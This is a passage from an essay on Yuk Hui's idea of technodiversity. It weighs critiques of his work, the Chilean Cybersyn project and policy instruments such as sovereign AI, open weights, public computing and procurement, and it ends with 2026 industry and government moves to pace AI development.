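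Hui does consider how states might give up some of their power. Tan, in *Yuk Hui, 'Machine and Sovereignty'*, a review on the website of the journal *Theory, Culture & Society*, picks out three ideas. The Japanese philosopher Kojin Karatani imagined a state giving its military sovereignty to the United Nations as a gift. J. G. Fichte, writing in 1800, wanted states to close their borders to trade but thought science would still connect them, and Hui asks whether technical knowledge could be a gift of this kind. From Kant, Hui takes the idea that trade disciplines states, because those that behave badly lose business. This last idea fits poorly with Hui's other writings. He pointed out in 2017 that Kant's hopes for peace were followed by more wars, and in the earlier e-flux essay that trade and colonisation have always gone together.

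Tan mainly objects that the old problems of sovereignty come back. Hui relies on recursivity to keep systems open to the unforeseen, but a recursive system can also absorb whatever challenges it. If a community builds its own assistant because the big companies ignore its customs, one of those companies can study the assistant and add a setting for those customs to its own product. Tan finds no definitive answer to this in the book. The gap is serious because Hui himself warned that organic systems tend to absorb everything.

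Her objection to the gift is less damaging. Following Jacques Derrida, she argues that a repaid gift becomes an exchange, so a state that gives its army to the United Nations and gets security in return has made a bargain. That may be true, but a defender of technodiversity can accept bargains. Programmers have long published code on condition that anyone who distributes a modified version publishes that too, and this has kept a great deal of software from becoming proprietary.

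Zaitsev (2025), in *Machines, Spirits, and Planetary Futures*, asks why anyone would act on Hui's programme. He reads Hui as defending diversity mainly because uniform systems become unstable and collapse. But nobody fights for a system's resilience unless they already value the lives it supports. Te Hiku's volunteers suggest an answer. They gave their recordings because the language was theirs, not to keep the world's technical systems stable. Such attachments supply the motive that Hui's argument lacks, though nationalists also exploit them. Zaitsev also wonders how much room for democratic deliberation remains if technology shapes politics as deeply as Hui says.

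De Boer is more sympathetic but ends with a similar request. He wants to know which relations to technology are reasonable and which are arbitrary, and he hopes for a politics of action as well as thought.

Hui had already conceded some of this. He writes in the preface that he has no specialist training in political or legal thought and that the study is far from complete. In the introduction he says that he isn't proposing a "grand politics" for dividing up the planet, partly because anyone who thinks on too large a scale loses sight of locality. He also regards the state as one stage in the history of planetary thinking, not as its opposite. These are fair answers to a reader who expected a blueprint, but they don't help someone who has to decide next year's budget. A different technics needs money, people with the authority to start it, and a law that stops others from closing it down.

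Hui illustrated his introduction in e-flux with a picture of Project Cybersyn, which he doesn't discuss in the essay. Cybersyn was Chile's attempt, between 1971 and 1973 under President Salvador Allende, to manage its nationalised industry with a network of telex machines linked to one mainframe computer, software that checked how factories were performing, an economic simulator and an operations room. The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer designed it around the political idea that factories should get the first chance to solve their own problems. When the software found a problem, it alerted the factory first, and the ministry only if the factory hadn't solved it within a set time. Newspapers still suspected that Cybersyn was a tool of central control. During a truckers' strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct the lorries that were still running. The military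 abandoned the project after the coup of September 1973.

Cybersyn counts against Hui's low opinion of the nation-state, since a state paid for it and gave it its purpose. It also shows that a distinctive design doesn't depend on who owns the underlying technology. Cybersyn had an American mainframe and a British designer, yet nobody in either country had built anything quite like it. Its end shows that a technics that depends on one government lasts only as long as that government does.

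### A different technics or a different owner?

Technodiversity requires different purposes, as Kunstkritikk points out. The instruments governments already have can therefore be tested by whether they let people build or keep systems with a different purpose, or a different relation among their users, from the leading companies' products. An instrument that only changes who owns the same kind of system does not protect a different technics.

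Sovereign AI programmes, in which a government pays for models and computers under national control, mostly fail to keep different technologies alive. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips for such programmes, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. Singapore's national programme trained its first SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages from scratch, but built later versions on open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. That was sensible, because it gave speakers of Thai or Tamil better models for less money, but it leaves Singapore with an adaptation of other people's work.

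Tan gives a further reason for doubt in her review, arguing that states can't recognise how much of the outside is already inside them, as when delivery and finance platforms run on labour from poorer countries. A national AI model may likewise depend on foreign text and minerals and on data workers abroad.

Switzerland's Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, comes closer to passing. Its makers published the code and parameters and documented the data. They removed text from websites that had since asked AI developers not to collect it. They also left a small share of the words out of the error calculation during training, to make it harder for the model to memorise whole passages. A view about what one owes to authors thus changed the mathematics of training. But Apertus was still trained to predict the next word and is still a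 general-purpose model, so it differs from other models more in its makers' conduct than in its purpose.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its maker can't cut people off or change the version they are using. A cooperative can run one on its own machine for a use the maker never considered. But the cooperative inherits all the base model's tendencies, as Varshney's add-ons do, and the maker decides whether to release another version. Open weights allow people to do something different but give them little help in doing it. They may also spread one base model more widely than a closed product would, which would make technology more uniform.

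Public computing capacity can do more, depending on who allocates it and for what. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers in the BigScience project trained a model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, with a grant worth about three million euros. Groups who knew the languages helped choose the texts, which covered 46 natural languages, and the licence prohibited certain harmful uses. ChatGPT appeared four months after BLOOM and soon overshadowed it. BLOOM was technically conventional, but its makers chose the data in an unusual way that no company had a commercial reason to pay for. If a committee gave computing time only to projects likely to match the leading models, it would fund copies of those models.

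Procurement is probably the strongest instrument, because a buyer can specify a technology's purpose. A school authority could announce that it will pay for an assistant built for a whole class, along the lines of Hui and Halpin's group network. Few companies would build one now, since few customers ask for it. Procurement can also reduce technological diversity. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, as the government understands those words. Since companies would rather not maintain separate versions for each customer, one large buyer's requirements may end up in everybody's model.

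International agreements could protect the right to use the other instruments. The nearest precedent is UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, which member states adopted by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. It affirms that a state may support its own films, books and music. An equivalent for technology would let a government favour a local system without breaking trade rules. But when the United States challenged China's restrictions on imported books and films at the World Trade Organization, China invoked the convention and still lost the main points in 2009. China's restrictions also served its censors, so a treaty that protects diversity between states may help governments suppress it at home.

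| Instrument | Who gains control | What can differ in the technics |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI programme | A government or national company | Languages, data and conduct, but seldom the purpose |
| Open-weight model | Anyone who can afford to run it | Uses and adaptations, on an unchanged base |
| Public computing | Whoever receives an allocation | Almost anything the committee will support |
| Procurement | The public buyer | The purpose, and who uses the system together |
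| Cultural treaty | The state | Nothing directly, but it makes room for the others |

None of these needs planetary thinking, and a city council could start with the fourth. But each depends on a government that has a goal other than catching up, and most governments have set up their AI programmes because they fear falling behind. Hui's complaint about competition between states therefore still applies.

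### What slowing the race would do

If the fear of falling behind is the obstacle, a slower race might help. In the growth model used earlier, a society that borrowed moderately stayed within reach of its neighbour only if the neighbour grew at ordinary rates. In the autumn of 2026, companies and governments made three moves that might look like the start of a slowdown.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei in general terms, ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. Letting evaluators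 in gives outsiders more visibility, which earlier cases of restraint had and AI lacked, but it doesn't slow anything by itself.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes describe it as a voluntary promise to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

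After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune, and Axios reported that the next exchange is due by November. The two governments have agreed to talk, but as of early October they hadn't announced any limit on what either may build.

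The incident channel is the easiest of these to reconcile with technodiversity, because it lets two societies remain different and still avoid an accidental war. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, neither had to adopt the other's weapons or way of life. The diplomats did this without any philosophy of technics. Coexistence in Hui's sense would have to include at least this kind of arrangement.

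Coordinating the pace is more ambiguous. It would give smaller builders time, and governments could use that time to fund alternatives. But if the leading companies set the pace among themselves, they also preserve their lead, and they have an incentive to define a responsible developer as one that resembles them. A hypothetical outside audit costing $1 million would take 0.005 per cent of the revenue of a $20 billion company, but half the budget of a language cooperative with $2 million. The accord binds only its signatories, but insurers and public buyers may come to expect everyone to do what the largest firms have promised.

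Britain's railways show how a sensible standard can eliminate a design. In the 1840s the Great Western Railway ran on a wider track than most other lines, and its engines were faster in official trials. Where the two widths met, as at Gloucester, porters had to move every load from one train to another. In 1846 Parliament required the narrower width for new passenger lines, mainly because so much more of it already existed. Travellers and merchants benefited, and the Great Western gave up its last broad track in 1892.

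A Swahili health assistant and a programming agent don't have to share a design, but they do need some common limits, because an agent that breaks into a stranger's server does the same harm whatever cosmology its makers hold. Regulators could require every agent to keep to the systems it has permission to use, and require that a named person be able to stop it. Builders would still be free to give the agent any purpose they liked. Requiring every developer to run the tests, filters and reporting lines of the six companies would make other designs expensive and some of them impossible. Regulators in other fields are familiar with this distinction. For example, a building code can require brick walls, or it can require that a wall resist fire for an hour and let the builder choose the material.

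The companies and governments now writing the rules for AI have little reason to prefer the first kind. All six signatories of the accord are American, and the dialogue has two members, each of which wants its own companies to win. People who build for a small language or a single hospital are not represented in either.
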